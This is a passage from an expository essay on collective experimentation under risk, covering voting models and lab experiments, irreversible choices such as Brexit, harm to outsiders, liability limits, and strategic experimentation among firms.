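The results were nearly the reverse. On average, majority groups earned 3.03 tokens less than they would have by always choosing the safe project, and groups without the middle vote earned 14.43 less. Majority groups stopped 33% of the time with one signal, instead of always, and 41% of the time with none, instead of never.

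| Signals by the final vote | Best choice for the group | Adopted the risky project, majority rule | Adopted it, no middle vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 8% | 12% |
| 1 | Safe | 22% | 36% |
| 2 or 3 | Risky | 75% | 94% |

Skipping the middle vote saved good projects, as the theory predicted, but it also let through more bad ones. The groups lost more than twice as much on these as they gained from the good ones.

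Freer and colleagues blame the players' mistakes, particularly a tendency to vote for the risky project whatever the evidence. In the final vote, players without a signal could only hurt themselves by supporting it, yet about a quarter of them did. Players made similar choices under both rules at that stage, but majority groups had already rejected some of the projects they might later have adopted by mistake. Neither risk aversion nor a dislike of unequal payoffs can explain the support for the risky project, because either would have made players more cautious.

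In a model fitted to the students' votes, players sometimes vote at random and sometimes support the project regardless. If at least 15% of otherwise careful votes go to the project regardless, majority rule does better than skipping the middle vote, however rare random votes are. Even with no such bias, skipping the middle vote does better only if players vote at random no more than a fifth of the time. The estimated rates of random voting among the students were 21% to 25%, above that limit.

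Practice helped, but it did not change the ranking. In the last five of the 15 rounds, majority groups were about 8 tokens ahead of the safe project and the others about 1 token behind. Freer and colleagues caution that one person's mistake would matter less in a larger group. In the middle vote, a player without a signal who wrongly voted to continue after someone else's success gave up only about 4 tokens, or 21 cents, if the others played as predicted. The experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how people vote when they really fear being trapped.

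In *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, Hudja reports a closer test of Strulovici's model, with voting in continuous time and cases in which both groups and individuals should eventually give up. As the theory predicts, groups stopped earlier than both people deciding alone and the utilitarian optimum, and they continued longer as more winners appeared. But both groups and individuals gave up sooner than they should have, and further sessions suggested that neither risk aversion nor errors in updating beliefs was likely to be the cause.

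The students at George Mason were too keen on the risky option, while Hudja's subjects were too quick to drop it. One possible reason is that the students gave up no income by continuing, since nobody in their experiment earned anything until the end. In Strulovici's model, voters go without the safe income for as long as the trial lasts, and a run of days with no payoff may make them impatient. If that is right, a vote midway through a trial is a useful safeguard when voters give up nothing by continuing, but it could do damage when they give up income, because impatient voters would use it to stop too soon.

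Majority rule may also make groups hasty when their members share the same interests. In *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022) had people watch a moving line that gradually revealed which of two equally likely states was true. A correct guess earned $2, and watching cost 40 cents a minute. All members of a group saw the same line and received the same payoff, so neither the loser trap nor winner frustration could arise. The best policy was to guess once one state was 81% likely. People deciding alone stopped at 77% on average, and members of groups that needed unanimity did almost the same. Under majority rule, where two votes were enough, people decided much faster and were wrong more often.

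Reshidi and colleagues suggest that people hurry to vote because they want a say before others settle the matter. Their published version, *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (2025), again finds that groups decide faster but less accurately under majority rule, and that welfare is higher under unanimity. Strulovici's model leaves out this advantage of unanimity, but the finding applies to groups whose members want the same thing.

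In all these experiments, as in Strulovici's model, everyone affected by the decision has a vote, but the pedestrian from the next town has none. With three winners, the five neighbourhoods may together be only 1 a year better off than with the ordinary buses. If the trial harms outsiders by more than that, it is a loss overall, yet the rising quorum would let it continue. The model also assumes that voters learn from good news, which is why they tend to stop too soon. If they learn from accidents instead, a majority that has not yet been hurt may continue the trial for too long.

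## Votes when the news is bad or the choice is final

Suppose now that the five neighbourhoods learn from accidents instead of successes. The driverless buses make every neighbourhood better off by 1 a year, but in some neighbourhoods they also hit people, and the accidents turn that gain into an average loss of 3 a year. A neighbourhood's first accident shows that it is one of the losers. Until then, each day without an accident makes it more confident that the buses suit it.

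Strulovici outlines this version of his model and finds that a majority can now err in both directions. Once a trial is running, voters who have not been hurt have no reason to stop it unless an accident happens somewhere. Suppose two neighbourhoods have had accidents and three have not. The three will keep the buses if they are confident enough. But even if the buses suit all three, together they gain only 3 a year, while the other two lose 6. The council should have stopped the buses when they hurt a second neighbourhood, but a confident majority will keep them until they hurt a third.

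The same voters may be too timid at the start. Imagine a free trial that instantly shows every neighbourhood whether the buses suit it, after which the majority decides. If each neighbourhood believes it has a 50% chance of gaining, it has a 34% chance of gaining and keeping the buses, and a 16% chance of losing and having to keep them. Since a loser loses three times what a winner gains, all five vote against the trial, as they would at any belief below two-thirds. A council that cared about the total gain, net of losses, would accept the trial, because it could wait for the results and then keep the buses only if at least four neighbourhoods gained.

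An accident can even make the other voters more willing to go on. If everyone knows that one of the five neighbourhoods loses from the buses, the other four will accept the instant trial whatever they believe about their own chances of gaining. The known loser always votes to stop, so the buses stay only if they suit at least three of the other four. A second loser therefore has to keep them only if the remaining three all gain. Strulovici calls this an insurance effect.

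One of his earlier results holds for any kind of news. If there are enough votes to end the trial among people who would each end it if they had sole control, the group ends it too. Sharing control therefore never makes the deciding voters more willing to experiment. A group whose members face similar risks may still try something for longer than a person experimenting alone, because its members learn from one another's experience.

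### Turning down a better option

Voters never refused an option that was better on average than the safe one when only good news could arrive, but they may refuse it when both successes and harms can arrive. Strulovici's example has three unsure voters and a safe option worth 0. The risky option gives a winner 0.1 a year on average and a loser −1 a year. News is slow, since winners have successes at a rate of 0.11 a year and losers suffer harms at a rate of 0.10. A voter who gets no news becomes slightly less confident of being a winner, because winners get news at a slightly higher rate. The discount rate is 1.

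| Who decides | Belief at which they stop |
|---|---|
| One person in sole control | 0.9001 |
| Two unsure voters, when the third is a known loser | 0.9016 |
| Two unsure voters, when the third is a known winner | 0.9083 |
| Anyone who ignores learning | 0.9091 |
| Three unsure voters | 0.9095 |

Between 0.9091 and 0.9095 the risky option is slightly better on average than the safe one, yet the three voters refuse it because they worry about how the others will react to news. A voter who wins from the risky option would soon lose it, while one who is harmed could be left with it for years. If the first news is a success, the two voters who are still unsure each fear that the other will become the second winner, so they will stop within about a year and a half unless more news arrives. If the first news is a harm, the loser will side with whichever of the other two wants to stop. Those two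 are reassured that each has a veto, and they may carry on for nine years.

The effect is tiny here and appears only when news is slow and losses are ten times the size of the gains. It still matters for the theory, because a lone decision maker's option value can never be negative. Strulovici proves that a group's option value cannot be negative either if continuing requires a unanimous vote, since any one voter can then stop the trial.

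### When the disappointed leave

Unlike the neighbourhoods in the district, members of a company, a political party or a cooperative can leave. Gieczewski and Kosterina (2023), in *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations*, model organisations that members can join and leave freely, and find that these organisations tend to continue experiments for too long.

One of their examples is a dairy cooperative that can either sell fresh milk or try to develop a premium cheese. Farmers begin with different beliefs about the cheese, and the member with the middle belief decides. If we apply their illustrative payoffs to this case, a farmer working alone earns 1 a year, and a member earns 1.725 if the cooperative sells milk. If it tries the cheese, a member earns 6 on average if the cheese is good and nothing if it is bad. A farmer therefore stays only while he or she believes the cheese has at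 least a one in six chance of being good. Suppose starting beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a good cheese succeeds once a year on average, and the discount rate is 1.

Each year without a success makes every farmer more pessimistic. It also leads the most pessimistic members to leave, so the middle member is now someone who was keener to begin with.

| Years without a success | Farmers still in the cooperative | Deciding member's belief at the start | Deciding member's belief now | Belief now of the first deciding member |
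|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

A deciding member prefers stopping at once to continuing forever only if their belief is below 0.25. That belief keeps falling, but never below 2a/(a + g), where a is the income from working alone and g is the income from a good cheese. Here that limit is 2/7, or about 0.29, so the cooperative never gives up, even when it has hardly any members left. If the first deciding member had kept sole control, the experiment would have ended after a little under two years.

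Exit matters most when people lose little by leaving. If farmers could earn 1.3 on their own, the cooperative would never stop, however their beliefs were distributed, as long as those beliefs ranged all the way up to certainty. When working alone pays much less, more of the doubters stay and vote, and the cooperative eventually stops. It can even stop too soon if a deciding member fears that more enthusiastic successors would continue for far too long.

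Theranos, a blood-testing company, turned to fraud after failing for ten years to build its machine. Its board had nearly removed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, early on. Gieczewski and Kosterina argue that she kept control for many more years because too many of the people who had lost faith in her quit before they could form a majority.

Adding Strulovici's winners and losers does not change the conditions under which an organisation goes on for ever. Known winners join the remaining optimists and vote with them. Requiring a supermajority to change course makes the problem worse. Shareholder control can limit it, because a shrinking group of optimists would have to own most of the company. They would buy that much stock only at a very low price, at which sceptics would also buy in and take over.

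Members who leave the cooperative escape its losses, but a resident who resigns from a bus committee in protest gives up a vote and still faces the risk from the buses when crossing the street.

### Voting on something nobody can undo

All these groups could stop when they liked, but the road through the old wood could not be undone once it was built. Even a council acting as one person sometimes did better to wait for information before building it. Messner and Polborn (2012) study votes on such decisions in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*.

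Their model has two periods. In the road example, each neighbourhood has a use for the road with probability one-half in each period, regardless of the period before. The road is worth 1 to a neighbourhood that has a use for it and 0 otherwise, and every neighbourhood pays c in each period that the road exists. The five councillors know whether their own neighbourhoods would use the road now, but not whether they will next period. They can build it now for both periods, or wait and vote again once they know more.

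Suppose a road is cheap (c = 0.15) and one councillor's neighbourhood has no current use for it. Building now is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20 to that neighbourhood. Under simple majority, waiting is worth 0.27, so the councillor votes to wait. If building requires four of the five votes, waiting is worth only 0.13, because next period's vote may well fail, so the councillor votes to build. All five councillors therefore support the road under the stricter rule. Under simple majority, only those with an immediate use for it do, and they have the required three votes only half the time.

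If the road is expensive, with c = 0.76, even a neighbourhood that can use it at once expects to lose 0.02 by building it. If the council could decide only once, everybody would vote no. But when it can postpone the decision under simple majority, waiting is worth −0.04 to each neighbourhood, because three others might vote to build the road next period when this one has no use for it. So councillors whose neighbourhoods can use the road at once vote for it, even though they expect to lose by building it. Being able to postpone the decision leaves the average neighbourhood 0.18 worse off. If four votes are required, waiting is worth slightly more than zero, so everyone votes no for now.

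A council usually has to choose its voting rule before it knows which projects will come up. Messner and Polborn assume that every c between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the council had to decide once and for all, simple majority would be the best rule. When it can wait, the best rule requires between 7/11 (about 64%) and two-thirds of the votes, rounded to a whole number of voters, which means four votes out of five here. Simple majority is then the worst rule, worse even than unanimity, because the council builds too many poor projects and voters put off good ones in the expectation of another chance.

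The option to wait can't hurt a lone decision maker, who can always ignore it. But Messner and Polborn find that in groups of more than five, the option leaves voters worse off on average than if they were forced to decide immediately, even under the best voting rule.

The more closely a voter's gains next period resemble today's, the better people can predict their own interests, and the closer the best rule is to simple majority. Making the project partly reversible changes the best rule less than one might expect. If there is up to a 50% chance that the group will be able to undo the project in the second period, by the same majority it needed to build it, the best rule for groups of 31 or more requires between 64% and 75% of the votes.

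### When one side can ask for another vote

A two-period model leaves out a common situation, in which one result settles the matter and the other lets people raise it again. In the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, a vote to remain could have led to another referendum, but a vote to leave was hard to reverse. Leaving required only a simple majority, while Montenegro's 2006 referendum required 55% for independence.

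*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models a large electorate that votes in every period until it leaves. Staying is worth 0.5 per period to everyone. Leaving is worth 1 per period to people who gain from it in that period and nothing to the rest. Both the share of people who gain and who those people are change between periods. If leaving were reversible, the electorate should do whatever suited the majority at the time.

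When leaving is final, staying has an option value, because people can still leave later in better circumstances. Suppose the share who gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and a payoff next period is worth 90% of the same payoff now. The electorate should then leave only if at least 76% gain, but under simple majority it leaves as soon as half do. Each voter's own gain or loss is large enough to outweigh the option value, so people vote on how leaving would affect them now. Requiring a 76% majority to leave would fully correct this.

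The mistake can be worse when people should never leave. Suppose that small shares are likelier than large ones, with the likelihood falling in a straight line to zero at 100%. On average a third of people gain from leaving, and a majority gains in only one period in four. Let next period's payoff count for 82% of today's. A voter who would gain at present can then expect the following totals:

| What happens | Value to a voter who would gain from leaving now |
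|---|---|
| Everyone stays for ever | 2.78 |
| The electorate leaves now | 2.52 |
| It stays now, but leaves the next time a majority gains | 2.46 |

Even this voter would most like to stay forever. But a voter who expects the others to leave soon does better by leaving at once and enjoying this period's gain. Expectations are therefore self-fulfilling, since the electorate leaves at the first opportunity if everyone expects to leave soon and stays if everyone expects to stay. Requiring 57% to leave removes the bad outcome in this example, because departure would then be too distant for voters to treat it as inevitable.

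Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting the requirement too low can do far more damage than setting it too high. If voters should never leave, the loss from an early departure can grow without limit as they put more weight on the future. If they should leave eventually and the requirement is too high, the loss stays limited, because some voters who would lose from leaving now vote for it anyway to avoid a long wait.

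They also suggest a two-sided rule, under which either side wins for good if it reaches a set supermajority, and otherwise everyone votes again. Shortly before the British referendum, Nigel Farage, who campaigned to leave, said that a 52–48 result for remaining would be "unfinished business" but that a two-to-one result would end the matter. In the example with three totals, the electorate never leaves in any equilibrium under the two-sided rule, whatever the supermajority. Whenever most people lose from leaving, they have a chance to settle the question by staying for good, so leaving no longer looks inevitable. But if circumstances sometimes justify leaving, somebody still has to set the right threshold.

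### When approval ends the learning

Voters in the last two models learn while they wait, and under simple majority they often act too soon. In *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Ginzburg (2024) describes a committee that also learns only by waiting, but waits too long. The committee has two factions with opposed interests, and both must approve.

His example is a railway through two regions, A and B. Each region would pay a cost c, and a firm would then open a factory worth 1 in one of them. Once the regions learn which one the firm has chosen, the losing region blocks the railway for good. They can agree only while both still have a reasonable chance of getting the factory.

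Suppose that A has a 60% chance at first, that c is 0.3 and that the regions are very patient. The only news that can arrive is that the firm has chosen A, so silence gradually lowers A's chance. Approving the railway now would give A an expected 0.3 and B an expected 0.1. B prefers to wait until A's chance has fallen to 30%, the point at which A would withdraw its support. Waiting gives B an expected 0.23 and A an expected 0, with a 43% chance that news from the firm will stop the railway first. Together, the regions can expect 0.40 from approving at once but only 0.23 from waiting, so a deadline that forced them to approve now or never would increase their combined gain.

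Raising the cost to 0.45 increases the probability that the railway is approved from 57% to 73%. A would now withdraw when its own chance fell to 45%, so B has to agree sooner. Ginzburg suggests this may help explain why governments approve so many expensive transport projects before anyone has studied who will benefit.

One faction in Ginzburg's committee delays because waiting gets it better terms. Nobody there risks being outvoted, unlike the unsure voters in Strulovici's model. The table compares these models with the good-news version of Strulovici's model.

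| Model | What the voters learn from | Can they go back? | Can members leave? | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strulovici, good news | Successes during the trial | Yes, until winners have a majority | No | Stops too soon while unsure voters decide; may go on too long once winners do |
| Strulovici, bad news | Harms during the trial | Yes, if a majority wants to | No | May refuse to start, or go on after too many people have been hurt |
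| Strulovici, both kinds of news | Successes and harms during the trial | Yes, if a majority wants to | No | Tries too little, and may refuse an option that is better on average |
| Gieczewski and Kosterina | Successes during the trial | Yes | Yes | Often goes on too long, perhaps for ever; sometimes stops too soon |
| Messner and Polborn | The passage of time | No, or only with luck | No | Simple majority builds too many poor projects and delays good ones |
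| Moldovanu and Rosar | Changing circumstances while they stay | Not after leaving | No | Simple majority leaves too easily |
| Ginzburg | News that arrives before approval | Not after approval | No | Waits too long |

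## When those exposed have no say

In the voting models, everyone who bore the consequences also had a say in the decision. Now suppose that the voters agree about everything and all the danger falls on people without a vote.

### Five voters and twenty outsiders

Driverless buses are worth 1 per period to each of five voters. Twenty outsiders live in the next town but walk through the district every day. They gain nothing from the buses, and each loses 1 per period if the buses are dangerous. There is a 30% chance that the buses are dangerous, and one period of service will show everyone whether they are.

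The voters care about the outsiders to some extent. Let w be the weight they give to an outsider's loss, where 0 means that they ignore it and 1 means that they count it like their own. To the voters, one period of service is then worth

5 − 0.3 × 20w = 5 − 6w,

which is positive as long as w is below about 0.83. If the buses prove dangerous, a further period is worth 5 − 20w, so the voters will want to stop only if w is above 0.25.

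Suppose a board of five has w = 0.5 and can withdraw the buses. Counting voters and outsiders equally, society expects to lose 1 in the first period. After that, it expects to gain 3.5 per period, because there is a 70% chance that the buses are safe and bring in 5 per period, and a 30% chance that the board withdraws them. A board that cared about outsiders as much as about itself could do no better. If the board can't withdraw the buses, it still starts the service, because it expects to gain 2 per period by its own reckoning, but society expects to lose 1 in every period.

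| Weight on outsiders' losses | What society expects if the board can withdraw the buses | What society expects if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The board starts and never stops: −1 per period | The board starts: −1 per period |
| 0.5 | The board starts, and stops if there is danger: −1, then +3.5 per period | The board starts: −1 per period |
| 0.9 | The same: −1, then +3.5 per period | The board does not start: 0 |

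The board in the last row would refuse to run the service for only one period, which it values at −0.4. If it can withdraw the buses, it starts the service anyway because it expects to gain in later periods. The limit of 0.83 therefore applies only to boards that cannot withdraw the buses or that ignore later periods.

The two limits differ because a board deciding whether to stop knows that the buses are dangerous, while a board deciding whether to start knows only that there is a 30% chance they are. Refusing at the start therefore takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as much concern as stopping later. If danger were 90% likely, the limits would be 0.28 for refusing and 0.25 for stopping, so almost any board that would stop after bad news would also refuse an irreversible start. Partial concern is least reliable when lasting harm is possible but unlikely. The board with w = 0.5 will accept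 an irreversible deployment with up to a 50% chance of danger, although society should accept no more than 25%. If the deployment is reversible and next period's gains count for 90% of today's, the board will accept up to a 91% chance and society should accept up to 77%, so the board decides wrongly only when the chance of danger is between those two figures.

### What the example assumes

With a half-concerned board, society can still expect to gain even if detection is slow. If the probability of detecting dangerous buses is only 10% in each period, society's total expected gain over all periods, with the same discounting, falls from 30.5 to about 11. It becomes a loss only if that probability is below about 3%. The board also doesn't have to be certain that it can withdraw the buses. Deployment is worthwhile for society as long as the chance of being stuck with dangerous buses is under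 75%.

The assumption that the voters' gains stay the same matters more. Once the buses are running, people may sell their cars and so gain more from the service. If each voter comes to gain more than 2 per period, the board with w = 0.5 will no longer stop after bad news, although society should continue only if each voter gains more than 4. The board must also keep giving outsiders the same weight once it is used to the service, and it must hear about their injuries.

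The harm must also stop when the service stops. If the harm is permanent, like the hearing damage considered earlier, the calculation is the same as for buses that the board cannot withdraw.

Finally, the example adds up gains and losses across people. The outsiders expect to lose 6 in total in the first period and gain nothing later. The voters might promise to compensate them, but if the buses are dangerous, the outsiders will lose 20 in that period and the voters will have gained only 5 to pay them with.

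### Sharing the danger

Voters who care nothing for outsiders may still be careful if the buses can hit them too. If dangerous buses harm each voter by slightly more than 1 per period, these voters will stop the buses after bad news. But they will refuse an irreversible start only if the harm to each of them is more than 3.3. People may therefore be exposed enough to withdraw a harmful product, but not enough to refuse to release one that they can't withdraw.

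Shared exposure works best when the people who decide cannot avoid the risk, such as councillors whose children walk to school along the route. It works less well for harm that lasts or arrives late, because by then the councillors may have moved away or died, and much of the harm will fall on people not yet born at the time of the vote.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys AI and suffers losses from cyberattacks as a result. The firm holds back to avoid those losses. But if some of them fall on outsiders, the firm never deploys less than would be best for society, and it may deploy more. A regulator who cannot control how well the firm defends itself has to rely more on limiting deployment.

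Competition can make people less cautious even when they bear the risk themselves. In an online experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played companies racing to develop a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, and each player's risk fell only on that player. The experimenters found that falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development, even though this put their own progress at risk.

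### Keeping the ability to stop

The ability to stop protects outsiders only if someone wants to use it. It makes no difference for a board with w below 0.25. When voters have different interests, those who would have stopped can also lose control of the decision through the loser trap.

A board that would bring back the old buses if necessary may still not pay enough to keep them. With later gains discounted as before, keeping the old buses in a depot is worth 40.5 to society but only 13.5 to the board with w = 0.5, because the board counts half of the harm this would prevent. If the depot costs 20, the board will sell the old buses. It will then start the service anyway, even though its limited concern was sufficient only because it could bring the old buses back.

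### Liability and the judgment-proof problem

If the outsiders could sue for everything they lost, a company running the buses would have to take their losses into account even if it cared little about them. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls injurers "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what they legally owe. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

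A company has $1 billion in assets and a product with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company expects to pay only $10 million because it can't pay more than its assets. If the product would earn a $100 million profit, the company will release it, and society will lose $400 million on average. Liability makes the company act as if it weighted the harm at 0.02, far below the 0.25 at which the five voters would stop after bad news.

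The company will also take too little care. Suppose an $8 million safety measure would halve the chance of the disaster. It would save society an expected $250 million but the company only $5 million, so the company will not buy it. This assumes strict liability, under which the company owes damages whenever it causes harm.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes the company liable only if it took less care than the law required. If the law requires the safety measure, the company can escape liability by adopting it. That saves an expected $10 million, so the company would pay $8 million for the measure, but not $12 million. However, a company that has taken the required care owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it can ignore the other $250 million of expected harm when it decides whether to release the product, even if it has enough money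 to pay.

Lasting harm makes the shortfall worse because the harm keeps growing while the assets do not. In the bus example, a company with assets of 20 could pay for one period of harm in full. If nobody can stop the harm, it totals 200 with the same discounting, and the company can pay for only a tenth of it. If victims discover their injuries after many years, the company may no longer exist.

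Insurance could fill the gap, since an insurer can pay claims that would bankrupt its customer. But the companies that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it. Full cover for the $50 billion would cost at least $500 million, and $490 million of that would pay for losses the company would never bear. A company indifferent to risk will buy no insurance. Shavell shows that a risk-averse company also buys none if its assets are below a critical level. Above that level, it buys full cover and takes the right amount of care, provided insurers can see how much care it takes.

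A company with full cover pays for the whole expected harm through its premium, so it will release the product only if the benefit is larger. Whether insurance also encourages care depends on what the insurer can check. An insurer can easily check that a nuclear power station has a safety device and charge less for it. It may be unable to tell how well the owner trains the operators, and then insurance can reduce the owner's reason to train them. Insurance is therefore most useful when the company must buy it and the insurer can see the important precautions. Shavell (2005) also considers requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they may engage in a risky activity. But insurers have limited assets too, and money cannot replace everything that might be lost.

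### Reputation and professional norms

A company may also fear losing its customers, but this fear cannot deter a company with only one product from a bad release. If customers leave, the company loses at most the future profit from that product, which it would not have had without the release. A bus manufacturer that also sells lorries and trains could lose profit from those as well.

The people hurt in the example, however, are not customers, so they can't punish the company by staying away. Reputation protects them only if passengers care enough about strangers to stop riding its buses and somebody traces the harm to the company, which can take as much work as it did for RotaShield. When harm lasts, this penalty has the same weakness as liability, because a company that has already lost all its customers gains nothing by being careful.

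Professional norms work differently because they can apply before anyone has been hurt. An engineer can refuse to approve buses that lack a tested way of shutting them down without knowing how much harm they would cause or who would pay for it. Such a norm can protect outsiders even from a company with no assets, provided managers cannot replace the engineer with someone more willing. Norms help less with a new kind of product, because the profession may not yet know which precautions to insist on.

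### Leaving the testing to others

In the cases so far, the people deploying the product have been too willing to experiment on others. When several deployers could each try it, and each would bear the losses from its own trials, they usually experiment too little. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, describe the information from a trial as a public good. Everyone can use it, but only the party running the trial bears the losses, so each has a reason to leave the testing to others.

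Keller and colleagues describe health authorities in different places that could try a new drug. Like the fifteen cities considered earlier, the authorities stop at the same cut-off as a single authority would. They also slow down well before that point, each giving the drug to fewer and fewer patients. They do better if they take turns trying it.

Bolton and Harris found an opposite effect, which they call encouragement. A player may run a trial now in the hope that a good result will persuade others to run more. This effect disappears in the model of Keller and colleagues, because a single success proves that the drug works, and the authority that had it then has nothing more to learn from others.

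When people learn from accidents, trying something new again encourages others to try it. In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) give the example of Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after several fires on Boeing's 787 in which investigators suspected lithium-ion batteries. In their model, a good new machine never breaks down, so one breakdown proves that the machine is bad. A period without breakdowns is only weak evidence that the machine is good, so a manufacturer that gets through one can draw others into trying the machine and then learn from their experience.

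In their numerical example, the old machine costs 2 per period. A bad new machine breaks down once per period on average, and each breakdown costs 8. The discount rate is again 1.

| Who decides | Highest chance that the new machine is bad at which they will try it |
|---|---|
| A manufacturer that ignores learning | 25% |
| One manufacturer alone | 40% |
| Two manufacturers deciding separately | 46% |
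| Two manufacturers acting in their joint interest | 50% |

Two separate manufacturers are bolder than one alone but still too cautious. If the chance that the machine is bad is between 33% and 46%, they also use it only part of the time, so they learn more slowly than they should. In the most unequal equilibrium, the manufacturer that goes first does better than the one that waits. If the first gets through the riskiest stage without a breakdown, the other has to take over the testing.

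Laboratory subjects also leave the testing to others. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) compared groups whose members all faced a risky option of the same quality with groups in which each member's option was independent of the others'. Where the quality was shared, members could learn from one another, and they tried the risky option less and earned more. They also switched between options more often, and for more of the time only one member was trying the risky option.

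Threats can reduce this kind of free-riding. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021), everyone stops experimenting if one player fails to do its share, so each player knows that if it holds back, it will also lose the others' evidence. This threat can remove free-riding completely when evidence arrives in small pieces, but not when one success settles the question, because nobody would carry out the threat after a success. The model does not cover breakdowns, for which Bonatti and Hörner (2017) find that players do better if they can see how much the others are experimenting.

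### Waiting when adoption is final

If people can't undo their decision, they have even more reason to let others go first. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) models many small adopters who each decide when to adopt a technology permanently. Each adopter then keeps producing public evidence about how well it works. People take into account what they can learn by waiting, but not how adopting early would speed up learning for others, so they wait longer than is best for society.

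In one of their examples, the keenest adopter gains 1 from a good technology, the least keen gains nothing, and anyone who adopts a bad technology loses 0.5. If nobody could learn anything more, a person keener than 90% of the population would adopt once the chance that the technology was good reached 36%. By their formula, the same person waits until that chance reaches 67% if they can watch earlier adopters, and 97% if the evidence also has only a fifth of the noise.

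Better evidence can therefore make the loss from waiting larger. As the noise in the evidence disappears, a planner could learn the truth almost at once by having a few people adopt early, but individuals still learn at a limited speed because nobody wants to be first. Compared with a world where nobody learns, the planner has more people adopt while the technology looks doubtful and fewer once it looks promising, because the remaining adopters then benefit more from waiting.

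A single seller does not solve the problem. In Laiho and Salmi's *Coasian dynamics and endogenous learning*, buyers wait for other people's reviews. The monopolist takes this into account when setting prices, but sales are still too few and too slow.

### When others cannot see the results

Most of these models assume that everyone can see how a trial turned out. In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) study two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results. The players take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one that could be better or worse.

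If the other player keeps choosing the risky option, it may have had a success, it may still be experimenting, or it may be trying to look successful so that its rival will experiment too. Each player therefore stays more optimistic than it would if it could see the other's failures. Renault and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the players run at least as many trials as they would if results were public.

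Suppose a trial costs 1, a good option yields 4 half of the time, and a payoff one period later counts for half as much. If the players think there is a 50% chance that the option is good, it is best for them jointly to run two trials before giving up. When results are public, free-riding makes them stop after one failure. Keeping results private corrects this, because each of the two players then tries the option once. But if they start at 46%, it is best for them jointly to run only one trial, and with private results they still run two, which is too much experimentation.

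Renault and colleagues compare the number of trials two players run when the risky option is bad with the number that would be best for them together. They prove that the players run at most twice the best number and at most two trials fewer than it. The upper limit arises because each player may run as many trials as the pair should have run between them. Both limits hold if the players do not randomise and if they draw sensible conclusions from each other's choices. Equilibria that meet these conditions often do not exist when players are very patient, so the limits may not apply to such players. In a related model by Dong, where results are public but one player starts with better information, that player's continued effort can encourage the other in a similar way.

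These trials harm only the players. If outsiders bore some of the harm, secrecy would be worse for them than the limits suggest, because even the number of trials that is best for the two players would be too high for players and outsiders combined.

### Telling which error is likelier

Whether people try a risky product too much or too little depends on how their trials affect everyone else. Hörner and colleagues make this point about rival firms doing research, which have a reason to free-ride when the overall externality is positive.

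Keller and Rady's example can show how the value of free evidence balances against harm to outsiders. Suppose a breakdown still does 8 of damage, but the manufacturer responsible bears only a share of it and outsiders bear the rest. If the manufacturer's share is below 25%, the manufacturers will keep using the machine even after a breakdown proves it bad. Above 25% they will withdraw it, but they may still be too willing to try it. The last column of the table gives the share at which separate manufacturers would start trying the machine at the right point for everyone, including outsiders.

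| Manufacturers who see each other's results | Highest chance of a bad machine at which trying it is best for everyone | Share of the damage each would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 5 | 67% | 61% |
| 10 | 79% | 46% |

If manufacturers pay less than the share in the last column, they will try machines that are too likely to be bad, and if they pay more, they will turn down trials worth running. The share falls as the number of manufacturers rises, because more of them benefit from each trial and each has more reason to leave it to the others. Even at the right share, they learn too slowly, because near that point they use the machine only part of the time.

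A city council considering robotaxis will probably be too cautious, because the pedestrians at risk are mostly its own residents and it can learn from many other cities. A company with few assets and a product that mainly endangers strangers is likely to start too readily, particularly if it keeps its results to itself, since its rivals then learn little from the harm it does. Knowing that a choice is irreversible is not enough to tell which error is more likely. Neither the adopters in Laiho and colleagues' model nor the voters in the bus example could undo their choices, but the adopters waited too long because they bore the losses themselves, while the voters started too readily because outsiders bore them.

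The table also assumes that each manufacturer's decision affects only its own trials. If a harm spreads by itself, one deployment is enough to expose everyone. Suppose twenty councils could each release such a product, and each has a 10% chance of doing so because it cares too little about outsiders. The chance that at least one releases it is 88%, even if all the others wait for someone else to go first.

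## How people judge trials that put others at risk

In the last section, whether a board started or stopped a service depended on how much weight it gave to outsiders' losses. Psychologists have studied how people react to trials that someone else runs, and whether people take more risk for others than for themselves. Ethicists ask when a council may put strangers at risk.

### Accepting either policy but not the trial

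In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) asked 413 Americans to judge how a hospital director tried to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Each person read about only one of three choices. The director either printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, hung a poster of them in every treatment room, or randomly assigned patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster and compared the results. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

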